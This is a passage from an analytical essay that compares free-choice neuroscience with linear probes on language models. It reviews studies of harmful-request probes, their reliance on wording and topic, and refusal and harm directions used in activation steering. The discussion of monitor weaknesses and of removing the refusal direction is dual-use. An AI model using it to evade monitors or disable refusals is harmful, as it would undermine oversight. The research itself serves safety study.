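Lages and Jaworska also argued that a preference for one button could help the brain decoder. The original researchers had trained it on equal numbers of left and right presses, but the presses before those would still be unequal. This imbalance would help only if people switched or repeated buttons more often than chance. If each press were independent of the last, a person who favoured the right button would be just as likely to have pressed it before a left press as before a right one, so the previous press would not help predict the next.

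They do switch. Allefeld, Soon and colleagues (2013), in *Sequential dependencies between trials in free choice tasks*, re-examined the 12 participants in Soon's experiment and found that they changed buttons 65% of the time. A rule that predicted whichever press had most often followed the last one was right 64% of the time. The group, which included Haynes, stressed how close this was to random behaviour. Each press had an entropy (a measure of unpredictability) of 0.94 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. However, a coin that lands heads 65% of the time has about 0.93 bits, and one that lands heads 60% of the time has 0.97, so behaviour can be nearly random by this measure and still be as predictable as it was from the brain scans. Allefeld and colleagues made the better point that the rule's accuracy isn't directly comparable with the brain decoder's, since the decoder worked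 on patterns that combined many presses.

The simplest version of the objection is that the scanner was still picking up blood flow from the previous press. Bode and colleagues answered that the predictive patterns appeared on average about 15 seconds after the previous trial ended, and were absent at the start of a trial, when any leftover activity should have been strongest. Lages and Jaworska replied that short gaps between presses could concentrate leftover activity just before a decision, but they accepted that their own results did not overturn the fMRI findings.

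Bode and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument in that exchange, but the brain can remember the last press long after the blood flow has returned to normal. They conceded that an unconscious urge to respond with some regularity might contribute to the early patterns, and said that choices would still be predictable before awareness. That is true, but it doesn't show that the choice has already been made, because memory of the last press and a habit of switching would together predict the next press even if the person had not yet chosen it.

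Lages and Jaworska proposed a good test, which is to train the decoder on equal numbers of all four pairs of previous and current press (left-left, left-right, right-left and right-right). The previous press then doesn't help predict the current one, so a decoder that still works must be using something else.

### How noise can look like preparation

The readiness potential has a different problem, because researchers find it by starting from a movement and looking back. A game with a fair coin illustrates this. A counter starts at 0 and goes up by one for heads and down by one for tails, and the game ends when it reaches 10. Someone plays many games and lines up the records at the final toss.

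The last two tosses are always heads, since the counter can reach 10 only from 9, and 9 only from 8. The third and fourth tosses from the end are heads in 75% of games, and the fifth from the end in 69%. Every toss was fair, and nobody watching a game could have predicted the next one, but the average record still climbs faster and faster towards the finish, which can look like preparation. The climb appears because the records are lined up only where a run of heads reached 10, and never where one stopped at 9 and fell back.

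Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, proposed that something similar happens in Libet's task. In their model, a leaky stochastic accumulator, activity x changes in each short time step by

Δx = (I − kx)Δt + noise

Here I is a weak, constant input from the instruction to move at some point, and k is the rate at which activity leaks away. Without noise, x would settle at I/k, a little below the threshold for moving. Random fluctuations eventually carry x over the threshold, and the person moves.

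Schurger and colleagues chose the settings that best matched how long people waited before moving. Using the same settings, they lined up the simulated activity at the moment it crossed the threshold and averaged it. The average closely matched the early part of the real readiness potential (r² = 0.96).

If the model is right, activity should drift towards the threshold and away again all the time, including when no movement follows. The researchers tested this by adding random clicks to Libet's task and asking people to press as soon as they heard one. In the fastest third of responses, the voltage had already drifted in the direction of the readiness potential before the click. People couldn't predict the clicks, so they couldn't have been preparing for them. The fast responses were also spread evenly through the trials, so they can't be explained by people becoming more ready as they waited.

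They suggested using the word "decision" only for the crossing of the threshold, about 150 milliseconds before the movement. A similar fluctuation at another time might not have led to a movement. For the same reason, they expected false alarms to limit any device that infers an intention to move from these slow changes.

The experiment shows that the readiness potential *could* come from noise, but it doesn't prove that it does, as Schurger and colleagues acknowledged. Later evidence suggests that some preparation also occurs. In *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action* (Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues, 2018), people waiting for a target could skip ahead, either when they chose or when instructed. Brain recordings varied less from trial to trial before self-chosen skips than before instructed ones. The accumulator model could reproduce this if the noise also decreased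 before the action. The model is about *when* people move, so it doesn't directly explain how Soon's decoder could tell left from right.

### Leaning towards an option

Brain activity can influence a choice before the person has made it. *Where's the Noise?* (Hartmann, Lazar and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment with a picture that can look like either a face or a vase. Activity in a region that responds to faces, measured before the picture appeared, predicted which one people would see. Nobody can have decided what a picture shows before seeing it, so the earlier activity must have been a bias.

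The frontopolar patterns could be a bias too. The decoder was right only 60% of the time, either because fMRI poorly measured a decision the brain had already made seven seconds ahead, or because the brain was only leaning slightly towards one button at that point. In the second case, a perfect measurement might have done no better.

The reported time of the decision is uncertain as well. Lavazza describes an experiment in which Banks and Isham played a tone 5 to 60 milliseconds after a button press. The later the tone, the later people said they had intended to press. People seem to work out partly in retrospect when they formed an intention. Errors of this size matter to Libet's result, but Soon and colleagues pointed out that they can't explain a gap of seven seconds.

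Guggisberg and Mottaz object that an intention may become conscious gradually, and that people may report only the moment when it becomes final. This objection could apply to longer gaps. Bode and colleagues' questionnaires count somewhat against it. Some participants remembered thinking about the letters or their day between presses, but none remembered thinking about which button to choose.

These are also choices that don't matter. Haynes, quoted in Why Evolution Is True's *The “free will” experiment* (2010), acknowledged that scanners are poorly suited to studying decisions such as which house to buy or which job to take. When a person has no reason to prefer either button, a small fluctuation or the memory of the last press can determine the choice. Someone choosing a house has reasons, and activity that predicted the choice early might reflect them.

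Even trivial choices can't always be predicted early. Jeay Bizot (2023) compared movements that people made on instruction, planned in advance, or chose at the last moment. Preparatory activity began at least a second before the last-moment movements, but a classifier could not predict which movement a person would make until just before it.

Haynes argued in *Decoding and predicting intentions* (2011) that a causal chain can begin outside awareness before people make up their minds. All the objections above are compatible with that claim. The dispute is about whether the early part of the chain counts as a decision.

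### What the prompt fixes

Neuroscientists developed these arguments for brains, but they extend to language models, where the case against dating a decision by its predictability is stronger. A model's weights and the text so far fix the probability of every possible next token. *Cautious Next Token Prediction* (2025) gives the standard formula:

p(w | s) = exp(logit(s, w)) / Σᵥ exp(logit(s, v))

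Here s is the text so far, logit(s, w) is the score the model computes for token w, and the sum is over all tokens in its vocabulary. Multiplying the probabilities of a reply's tokens gives the probability of the whole reply. Adding up the probabilities of all harmful replies gives q(s), the chance that a reply starting from s is harmful. For a harmful request, this is the model's disposition to comply. Nobody could add up all these replies' probabilities in practice, but for given sampling settings q(s) has a definite value as soon as the user stops typing.

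If the software always picks the most probable token, q is either 0 or 1. The prompt and weights then determine the whole reply before the model processes anything, and anyone with a copy of the model could predict the reply perfectly by running it. If predictability showed that a choice had already been made, the model would have made all its choices before doing any computation.

A prompt might ask a model to multiply two six-digit numbers step by step, then write a poem if the product's digits add up to an even number and a recipe otherwise. The prompt and weights determine which one the model will write, but its activations may not represent which one until it has done the multiplication.

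The same goes for people if determinism is true, that is, if earlier events and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. An ideal predictor could then have foreseen a button press a century in advance, but nobody would say that the person made the choice a century ago. The choice would have been predictable all along, so we can't infer from its predictability when the person made it.

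Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) provide a real example in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*. They tested Qwen3.5-4B on puzzles with several candidate answers, and the model was right in 98.7% of 1,040 runs after writing out its reasoning. The outcome was therefore nearly certain when the prompt ended, but a small probe at that point identified the eventual answer only 17.8% of the time, no better than guessing. The probe may have missed something, but the result is what one would expect if the model had not yet worked out the answer.

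A successful early prediction is harder to interpret. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict whether each of two models would call a software tool. Before the model had written any reasoning, the best probes had AUROCs above 0.90 for both models on both sets of test questions. The researchers concluded that models can encode a choice of action before they begin to reason in text.

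A prompt can help predict a model's choice, just as earlier presses could help predict the next one in Soon's experiment. The prompts in the probe study listed the available tools, and on many questions the right action depended on whether one of them suited the request. A probe that detected only whether a suitable tool was available would predict the action well without detecting any decision. A probe should at least beat a text baseline and a prediction based on what the model did on similar prompts.

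Esakkiraja and colleagues also have causal evidence, which Bode and colleagues said their study could not provide. Esakkiraja's team took the difference between the average activations before tool calls and before other replies, and added it to or subtracted it from the model's activations. At the strongest setting, this changed between 11% and 79% of choices when the models reasoned before acting, depending on the model, the questions and whether the difference was added or subtracted. Doing the same with an unrelated direction changed no choices.

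So the direction does influence what the model does, but a bias would too. Raising I in the accumulator model makes a movement more likely even though no decision has been made yet. The early prediction agreed with the probe's reading at the end of the reasoning a little over 80% of the time, which suggests a strong leaning that the reasoning could still overturn.

### Sampling many replies from the same point

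Chat systems usually draw each token at random according to its probability, instead of always taking the most probable one. The activations for a given text stay the same, so two replies to one prompt can differ only because of the tokens drawn. A probe on the prompt can't predict those draws, so the best it can do is recover q.

This allows a high AUROC even when every outcome is open. If half the prompts have q = 0.9 and the other half q = 0.1, nine in ten harmful replies come from the first group and nine in ten harmless replies from the second. A probe that recovered q exactly would score

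AUROC = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.90

although every prompt could still have led to either kind of reply.

Researchers can estimate q by drawing n replies from the same text and counting the harmful ones, k. The estimate is k/n, with a standard error of √(q(1 − q)/n). If 70 of 100 replies are harmful, the estimate is 0.70, with a standard error of about 0.05. This method can separate the two explanations that fMRI could not. If the replies split 70 to 30, the outcome was still open at that point, however extreme the probe's score was. If all 100 are harmful or all 100 are harmless, the outcome was nearly settled, although a true rate of about 3% could still produce no harmful replies in 100. For an agent, researchers also have to restore the files and anything else the agent can act on before each new attempt.

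An outcome can be settled before the model has made a decision. In the multiplication example, all the replies might agree from the start, before the model had calculated anything. There would be better evidence of a decision if both the replies agreed and the activations already contained the outcome in a form the model went on to use. Showing intent would require more, because a reply can be nearly certain without being part of any plan.

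Repeating the count at successive tokens shows when the outcome becomes settled. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) introduced this method to look for single tokens that send a reply towards a different outcome, and found evidence of them in GPT-3.5. *Forking Fast* (2026) reports that the mix of outcomes, when measured with enough samples, stays stable for long stretches and then changes suddenly, sometimes after one token. With few samples, chance variation can look like a sudden change.

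Random draws can also recreate the coin game. For example, a prompt might have q = 0.3. The reply starts with "Sure" a quarter of the time, which raises q to 0.9, and with "I" the rest of the time, which lowers q to 0.1. The average q after the first word is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3, the same as before. This always holds, because q before a draw is the average of the values it could have afterwards, weighted by their probabilities.

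But three quarters of the *harmful* replies started with "Sure". Among them, the average q after the first word is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If someone collected only harmful replies, the average score of a probe that read q perfectly would climb from 0.3 to 0.7 after the first word, and then towards 1. The score climbs because they selected replies that ended badly, and the random draw of the first word did most to settle the outcome. Someone who saw only these replies might instead conclude that the model had been building up to the harmful answer.

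Han and colleagues found a rise in probe accuracy that had another cause. They aligned replies at the point where the conclusion first named the final answer. A probe for that answer was right 18% of the time sixteen tokens before that point, 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before. Two tokens after the answer, accuracy was back to 39%, which would be odd if the probe were detecting a settled decision.

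They suspected that the probe was reading the word the model was about to write, so they tested the moment just before the model first mentioned a *wrong* candidate. A probe trained to identify the next candidate mentioned was right 97% of the time, compared with 23% by chance, while one trained to identify the final answer was right 22% of the time, compared with 19% by chance. But with a different kind of probe and another model, Qwen3-8B, answering general-knowledge questions, the final answer was much easier to read than the next mention.

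Researchers can avoid an artificial build-up by choosing when to measure without regard to what comes next, as Schurger and colleagues did with their clicks. For example, they could read the probe at the tenth token of every reply, including those that end harmlessly, and sample a hundred continuations from that point in each. This would also show how often a high score is not followed by harmful output.

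## Is the probe reading only the topic or wording of the prompt?

Harmful requests tend to share subjects, vocabulary and phrasing, and a probe could learn these without detecting anything about harm. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) argued that many published probes do this. Some of its experiments support the conclusion much better than others.

### Accurate on familiar data, poor on new data

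The team collected seven sets of harmful prompts and four of harmless ones, and trained probes on the last layer's activation at the last token. When the test prompts came from the same two sets as the training prompts, the probes were right more than 98% of the time.

The researchers then trained the probes on harmless prompts from Alpaca and harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, and tested them on other sets. Across seven models, the probes caught 0% to 31% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench and 0.4% to 43% of those in AdvBench. They also wrongly flagged 5% to 21% of the harmless prompts in Dolly.

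These figures all depend on a threshold fixed during training. Suppose a probe flags any prompt that scores above 0, and every Dolly prompt scores −5 and every HarmBench prompt −1. The probe catches no harmful prompts, but its AUROC is 1.0, and moving the threshold to −3 would make it classify every prompt correctly. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* reports a shift like this. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, because the toxic prompts received lower scores.

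A shift of the whole scale can't fully explain Wang and colleagues' results, though. In 9 of their 14 combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged a larger share of Dolly's harmless prompts than of HarmBench's harmful ones. In the worst case, Gemma-3-27B with ForbiddenQuestions, it flagged 10.2% of Dolly and none of HarmBench, so a tenth of the Dolly prompts outscored every HarmBench prompt. The AUROC for that comparison could still be as high as 0.90, but any threshold that kept false alarms on Dolly below 10% would have missed every HarmBench prompt.

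The training data may explain the collapse. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca, AdvBench and HarmBench consist mostly of instructions. A probe trained to separate forbidden questions from Alpaca's instructions could simply learn to flag questions. It would then miss harmful instructions and flag harmless questions, of which Dolly contains many. Wang and colleagues didn't test this, but if this explanation is right, the collapse is strong evidence about this choice of training data and much weaker evidence about what a better-trained probe could detect.

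A better threshold doesn't always help, either. Schwarz left the probe unchanged but reset its threshold for matched pairs of harmful and legitimate requests, and the probe still made errors on pairs held back for testing.

### What an untrained network can do

Wang and colleagues compared their probes with naive Bayes classifiers, which score a prompt by how often its words, or sequences of two or three words, occurred in the harmful and harmless training prompts. On familiar data, these classifiers were right 84% to 100% of the time, and usually more than 95%, so counting words is enough to do well there. The probes may still work differently, since two classifiers can reach the same answers in different ways. In *Linear Probes Transfer*, probes clearly beat a words-only classifier on XSTest, but their accuracy fell more than the classifier's when both were moved to OR-Bench.

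Wang and colleagues' check on layers is more telling. Probes on the first layer, where the model has done hardly any processing, were right 94% to 98% of the time on familiar data. The probes read the last token, and the harmful prompts came from BeaverTailsEval, which is mostly questions. Llorente-Saguer removed punctuation, but Wang and colleagues don't mention doing so, so their probes could have relied partly on a final question mark.

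In an exploratory study, Maruyama and Pace examined 39 released copies of OLMo 3 7B saved throughout its training, starting with the random weights it had before training. For each copy, their probe was the difference between the average activations for harmful BeaverTails prompts and for Alpaca prompts. They tested it on new prompts from the same sources. The AUROC was already about 0.9 near initialisation, when the model had learned almost nothing.

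A probe can work on a model with random weights because those weights still turn each word into a distinctive vector. The activations therefore preserve much of the information about which words are in the prompt, and a linear probe can use it much as naive Bayes does. This makes a probe on a random-weight model a useful baseline. If the baseline has an AUROC of 0.90 and a probe on the fully trained model has 0.95, the model's training may have contributed only the 0.05 difference.

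They then had a language model rewrite the test prompts with different vocabulary but the same meaning. The AUROC fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 for the earliest copies, but was high again by the final chat versions. Training had evidently made the activations for similar requests more alike, even when the wording differed. However, the rewritten prompts kept their original topics, so the higher AUROC in the final versions could just as easily come from better topic detection as from detecting harm.

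### Harmless prompts with a harmful shape

Wang and colleagues next had GPT-4o replace the dangerous words in harmful prompts while keeping the structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes should not flag these cleaned prompts, but they flagged 63% to 92% of them across three models, four harmful sets and two harmless training sets.

GPT-4o then paraphrased the cleaned prompts, keeping their harmless meaning but changing how they were phrased. Most of the false alarms disappeared. These are the results for probes trained with Alpaca as the harmless set:

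| Model | Harmful set | Cleaned prompts flagged | Paraphrased prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | AdvBench | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | HarmBench | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 73.6% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 63.5% | 0.0% |

This is the paper's best evidence that these probes respond to wording. The objection about thresholds doesn't affect it, because the threshold was the same for both versions. Neither version was harmful, so the change in phrasing must have moved the scores.

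But the experiment doesn't show that the probes respond *only* to wording. Showing that would also require paraphrasing the harmful originals and checking whether the probes stopped flagging them. A probe that scored harmful prompts 5, cleaned ones 2 and Alpaca's −5 could flag every cleaned prompt and still rank all the harmful ones above them. Maruyama and Pace measured this ranking by running their OLMo probes on the same rewritten sets. The AUROC for harmful originals against cleaned prompts was between 0.5 and 0.7 at random initialisation and generally rose with training. This suggests that a trained model's activations do distinguish a harmful request from its cleaned version, even though a threshold learned from Alpaca might flag both.

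The cleaned prompts are also odd, because GPT-4o was instructed to choose replacements that sounded or looked like the originals, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money". A model might well read that as a misspelt request about money laundering, in which case it isn't much of a mistake for the probe to flag it.

Finally, Wang and colleagues tested the probes on the safe part of XSTest, which contains harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of them. The researchers attributed this to the alarming words, but XSTest's prompts are also mostly short questions. If the probes had learned to flag questions, they would have flagged many of these prompts even without the alarming words. Testing equally short questions with ordinary words would have distinguished the two explanations, but the paper doesn't report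 such a test.

Other probes have responded to words with no connection to harm. Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained 55 probes for different kinds of harm, each on ten harmful prompts and ten from Alpaca. Their average accuracy fell from 90% on familiar data to 65% on new data. The words that most strongly activated the "weapon" probe in one layer included "Talal", "Halifax", "Fairfield" and "the". The "data theft" probe in another layer shared nine of its top ten words with the "weapon" probe. With so few examples, it isn't surprising that the probes learned chance patterns in the training data.

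Wang and colleagues also asked the models directly whether prompts were harmful, and the answers were right at least 96.5% of the time on Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. They concluded that the models understand harmfulness and the probes fail to use that understanding. That may be so, but they didn't ask the models about the cleaned prompts, on which the probes had performed worst.

A related case suggests that when a probe reads only the topic or wording of a prompt, the cause is often the contrast between the examples it was trained on. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) studied probes meant to detect whether a model is being tested or used for real. Ordinary probes labelled more than 94% of real-use prompts as tests when those prompts were formatted like a benchmark. Probes trained on pairs in which format and context varied independently learned to detect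 the context at every layer examined. The activations already contained information about the context, but the original training data did not require the probes to use it instead of the format.

### Harmful requests across twelve models

Llorente-Saguer got far better results on new data than Wang and colleagues. The twelve models were the base, chat and abliterated versions of four small models, with about 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters each. The probes learned from AdvBench and Alpaca. Llorente-Saguer then tested them on harmful prompts from two other sets, ranked against either new prompts from Alpaca or harmless prompts from XSTest, which played no part in the fitting. These were the average AUROCs:

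| Harmful prompts from | Against Alpaca | Against XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.961 | 0.979 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.962 | 0.975 |

These figures don't depend on a threshold. The training data were also better matched, because both sets consist of instructions and Llorente-Saguer had removed the final punctuation.

Surprisingly, the XSTest column shows that these probes separated XSTest's harmless prompts from harmful ones slightly better than they separated Alpaca's. A probe that responded mainly to alarming words should have done worse on XSTest, so this result counts against a crude keyword detector. But XSTest's prompts are questions and the harmful sets' prompts are instructions, and that difference may have helped the probes separate them.

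Perplexity, a control that measures how poorly the model predicts a text, reached an AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.67, so the probes weren't simply detecting unusual prompts. Another control, a random direction, reached 0.54 to 0.74 after Llorente-Saguer chose whichever sign worked better. A random direction has no connection with harm, so the 0.74 suggests that the harmful and harmless sets differ in many ways at once. The study had no word-count classifier and no matched pairs of prompts on the same topic, so it can't rule out that a good topic detector would have done about as well as the probes.

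It also compared the probes with classifiers that read only the text. WildGuard and Llama Guard 3, two language models trained to label harmful content, had AUROCs of 0.998 and 0.994, slightly above the probes' 0.982. At a 1% false-alarm rate, they caught 99.6% and 93.2% of harmful prompts, while the best probes averaged 80%. Neither classifier had access to the activations of the model under test, so the probes' accuracy does not require any information about that model beyond its prompt. Results from base models, which have had no chat training, support the same conclusion, since the probes' AUROCs on them were within about 0.01 of those on other models in the same family.

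The study gives another reason not to treat the probe's direction as the model's own concept of harm. Llorente-Saguer fitted one direction from each activation's maximum value across the whole prompt, and another from only the last template token, where signs of a coming refusal can also appear. The two directions were 73° apart, where 90° would mean they had nothing in common. Llorente-Saguer then removed the last-token direction from the activations and fitted a new whole-prompt probe, whose AUROC was within 0.02 of the original's. Both directions separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, so their accuracy alone can't show which, if either, the model uses.

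### Asking the model to classify the prompt

If a model judges harm well when asked, a probe might be more accurate if the model is asked to make that judgement before the probe reads its activations. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, added a short instruction after the user's message that told the model to begin its response by labelling the input "malicious" or "benign". The probe read the activation at the end of this instruction, before the model wrote anything. The software then discarded the instruction, so it did not affect the reply the user saw.

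The researchers used three models and 13 sets of prompts, always testing on a set left out of training. They ranked the harmful prompts in each set against one shared pool of harmless prompts. Without a suffix, the AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.89 on HarmBench and at least 0.98 on AdvBench, the two sets on which Wang and colleagues' probes had collapsed. Training on a dozen varied sets and measuring ranking instead of accuracy at a fixed threshold gives a much better picture of what probes can do.

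Average changes in AUROC, in points out of 100, show which part of the suffix helps:

| Suffix | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant fact about the ocean | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| An instruction to read the message carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Label the input "A" or "B" | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
| Label the input "malicious" or "benign" | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |

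Asking for the labels A or B, which have no stated meaning, improved the ranking about as much as asking for "malicious" or "benign". David and Fomin suggest that asking the model to classify an input may make everything about it easier to read from the model's activations, or may bring out a tendency to sort inputs by safety in particular. They propose trying the same suffix with a probe for something unrelated to safety, such as the type of task.

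The meaningful labels did help when false alarms had to be rare. At a 1% false-alarm rate on Llama, they raised the share of harmful prompts caught by an average of 19.6 percentage points, while the labels A and B lowered it by 8.4 points. On HarmBench, the meaningful labels raised the share caught from 24% to 45%.

Different kinds of attack share some of the signal. The researchers computed a harmful direction from all the sources but one, without any suffix. On Llama and Qwen, this direction separated the remaining source's harmful prompts from the harmless pool with AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.96. On Gemma, the AUROC was only 0.74, and the directions for different sources were almost unrelated. Adding a suffix raised the AUROC to about 0.93. So in some models, a probe trained on one source may fail on another simply because their harmful prompts lie in different directions, and changing what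 the model is asked to do can make those directions more similar.

These results concern only the user's request. With the meaningful labels, the probe reads the model's activations at the point where the model is about to label the input as malicious or not, so a better result means a better classification of the input. A model might label a request malicious with the suffix present and still fulfil it once the software removed the suffix. David and Fomin do not claim that the probe detects harmfulness as such.

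### Evidence from more than one word

False alarms over single words are a practical problem for monitors that score a conversation as the model writes. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) studies probes for conversations about biological and chemical weapons, where legitimate experts use much of the same vocabulary as attackers. Earlier probes averaged the token scores in a sliding window of 16 tokens, then gave most of the weight to the highest-scoring windows, so one technical term could dominate the result.

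Their alternative takes the eight highest-scoring windows and averages them equally:

z = (1/8) × (sum of the eight highest window scores)

The training also penalises large variation in window scores within harmless conversations, which discourages isolated spikes. On the biological test sets, the AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B rose from 0.974 to 0.982. He and colleagues report that their probe catches about 36% more harmful conversations than earlier probes of this type at a 1% false-alarm rate.

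The method requires less independent evidence than its description suggests, because a new window begins at every token and the top eight windows can all contain the same word. If that word scores 47 and every other token scores −1, each 16-token window containing it averages (47 − 15)/16 = 2. The average of the top eight windows is then also 2, so a probe with a threshold of 0 raises an alarm because of one word. Training on harmless examples makes such extreme scores less likely, but the averaging doesn't rule them out.

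He and colleagues tested whether probes mistake innocent prompts for harmful ones because of their keywords. They combined about 64 words associated with biological weapons with 12 innocent settings, such as crossword clues, translations and spelling corrections, and kept 448 prompts that another model rated as clearly innocent. Every probe did worse on these than on the ordinary biological tests. The new probe beat the older sliding-window probe by only 1.5 points of AUROC on Llama and 2.7 on Qwen. The performance of a language model that the team had fine-tuned to classify the text dropped similarly, so reliance on keywords isn't limited to probes.

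The paper's better evidence against the idea that the probes read only wording comes from ciphers. The researchers encoded prompts in five ways, such as replacing each letter with a number. The existing probes did little better than chance on these prompts, with AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.67. After the researchers fine-tuned Llama to understand each cipher, the same probes reached 0.96 to 0.99 without retraining. The encoded text hadn't changed, so the improvement must have come from the model's new ability to understand it. In another test, a probe trained only on English had an AUROC of 0.997 on other languages, almost the same as that of a probe trained on all of them.

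These probes evidently detect something about meaning, but that could still be just the topic. A discussion of pathogens, once decoded, has the same topic regardless of who is asking or why. The labels also cover the whole conversation, including what the model has already written, so a high score can reflect harmful text that is already there. Although the paper's title includes "intent", none of these experiments distinguishes the model's plans from the content of the conversation.

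The remaining errors seem to come from the topic of the conversation. The probes still raised false alarms during long technical discussions between professionals. Most of the probes also flagged requests for help with a computer game like Plague Inc., in which the player tries to spread a disease.

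## Is the probe reading a judgement of harm or a tendency to refuse?

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues found in 13 chat models that removing one direction from a model's activations largely stopped it from refusing harmful requests, and that adding the direction made it refuse harmless ones. Other researchers often assumed that this direction represented harmfulness, and used an activation's position along it to predict whether a request was harmful.

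Arditi and colleagues computed the direction by subtracting the average activation for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones, so it was natural to assume that the direction represented harm. But chat models refuse nearly all plainly harmful requests and answer nearly all harmless ones, so the same subtraction also compares prompts a model refuses with prompts it answers. The researchers then chose the layer and token whose direction best controlled refusal, which favoured directions that represent refusal over ones that represent harm.

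The steered replies don't show whether the direction represents a judgement of harm or a tendency to refuse. With the direction added, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". The direction may have changed the model's judgement of yoga, or it may only have made the model start with "I am unable", after which danger is the usual reason to give.

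### Two positions and four groups of prompts

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied harmful prompts that models answer and harmless prompts that they refuse. They had noticed that chat models refused far fewer harmful prompts without the template tokens that normally follow the user's words. The request was the same, so part of what produces a refusal seemed to happen at those tokens. They therefore compared activations at the last instruction token with those at the last template token.

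They sorted plainly worded prompts into four groups, by whether the prompt was harmful and whether the model refused it. Refused harmful prompts and accepted harmless prompts formed two reference clusters. For the other prompts, the researchers checked which cluster the activation h was closer to, for example with the score

s(h) = cos(h, refused harmful) − cos(h, accepted harmless)

Here cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The answer depended on the position:

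| Prompts | Closer cluster at the last instruction token | Closer cluster at the last template token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model answers | refused harmful | accepted harmless |
| Harmless, but the model refuses | accepted harmless | refused harmful |

Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the end of the instruction clustered by harm, regardless of how the model responded. At the end of the template, they clustered by the model's behaviour, which fits Mishra and colleagues' finding that scores taken there track whether each model refuses. Zhao and colleagues also tested neighbouring tokens, but only activations at the last instruction token sorted both groups by harm in every model.

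The paper itself acknowledges that activations at the last template token might still cluster by harm if the model had misjudged these prompts. A model that mistook a harmful request for a harmless one would answer it, and its activation would lie near the harmless cluster. Clustering alone can't show whether the activation reflects this misjudgement or a tendency to answer.

The result at the last instruction token has a different weakness. Harmful requests that a model answers are still about harmful subjects, so they would fall with the other harmful prompts even if the activations represented only topic. The refused harmless prompts are better evidence against that explanation, because models tend to refuse harmless prompts that sound dangerous, yet these lay on the harmless side. Differences in final punctuation are also more likely to affect the last instruction token than the last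 template token.

### Asking the model whether a prompt could cause harm

Zhao and colleagues computed a harm direction by subtracting the centre of the activations for harmless prompts from the centre for harmful ones at the last instruction token. They took the refusal direction from the last template token. In Llama 2, the cosine between the two directions was only about 0.1, an angle of 84°. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.01. A low cosine doesn't prove that the directions represent different things, because a model could store the same information in different directions at different tokens.

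Steering didn't settle the question, because adding either the harm direction or the refusal direction to the activations for a harmless request made models refuse it. The harm direction may lead the model to represent the request as harmful and therefore refuse, while the refusal direction triggers refusal directly. Or both directions may just trigger refusal.

To distinguish a judgement of harm from a tendency to refuse, the researchers used a "reply inversion task", in which the two favour different answers to a harmful request. The prompt states what a user wants and then asks, "Could this user prompt cause harm?" The model must answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Judging the request harmful should therefore lead the model to say "Certainly", which usually begins a helpful reply, while a tendency to refuse would make "No" more likely.

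| What the user wants | Answer without steering | Harm direction | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| To make a cake | No | Added: Certainly | Added: No |
| To make a bomb | Certainly | Subtracted: No | Added: No |

On harmless instructions, adding the harm direction turned "No" into "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No".

The bomb example is more informative about the refusal direction than the cake example. Adding the direction leaves the cake answer at "No", which would also happen if the direction had no effect. But it changes the bomb answer from "Certainly" to "No", the opposite of what one would expect if the direction meant "harmful".

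The harm direction produces refusals on ordinary requests, so it doesn't simply make agreeable words more likely. It seems to act on something that both the refusals and the answers about harm depend on. A judgement of harm is an obvious candidate, but so is topic. If steering made a request seem to concern something dangerous, the model might well answer that it *could* cause harm, as even a toxicologist's question about poisons could.

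### Is "No" a refusal?

One reader objected that a model that answers "No" has answered the question rather than refusing to. If so, steering along the refusal direction failed to produce refusals in the inversion task, which would weaken the claim that the direction governs refusal.

The researchers partly agreed. They replied that "refusal direction" mainly describes what the direction does, and that the direction may work in a shallow way, by making the model more likely to write the words it learned to use when refusing. They expected that, without the instruction to answer "Certainly" or "No", the model would sometimes decline to answer and sometimes write something like "No".

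A probe along the refusal direction might therefore detect that the model is about to produce particular words, rather than that it has decided to decline. This objection barely affects the harm direction, because "Certainly" is not a refusal.

A later retest raised a more serious problem for the harm direction. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found that steering along a harm direction reversed 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. The Llama result then failed a control that compared the harm direction with random directions of the same size. In that comparison, the harm direction reversed no replies and pushed them towards "safe". Reblitz-Richardson therefore rests the causal claim on Qwen, where steering left two thirds of the replies unchanged.

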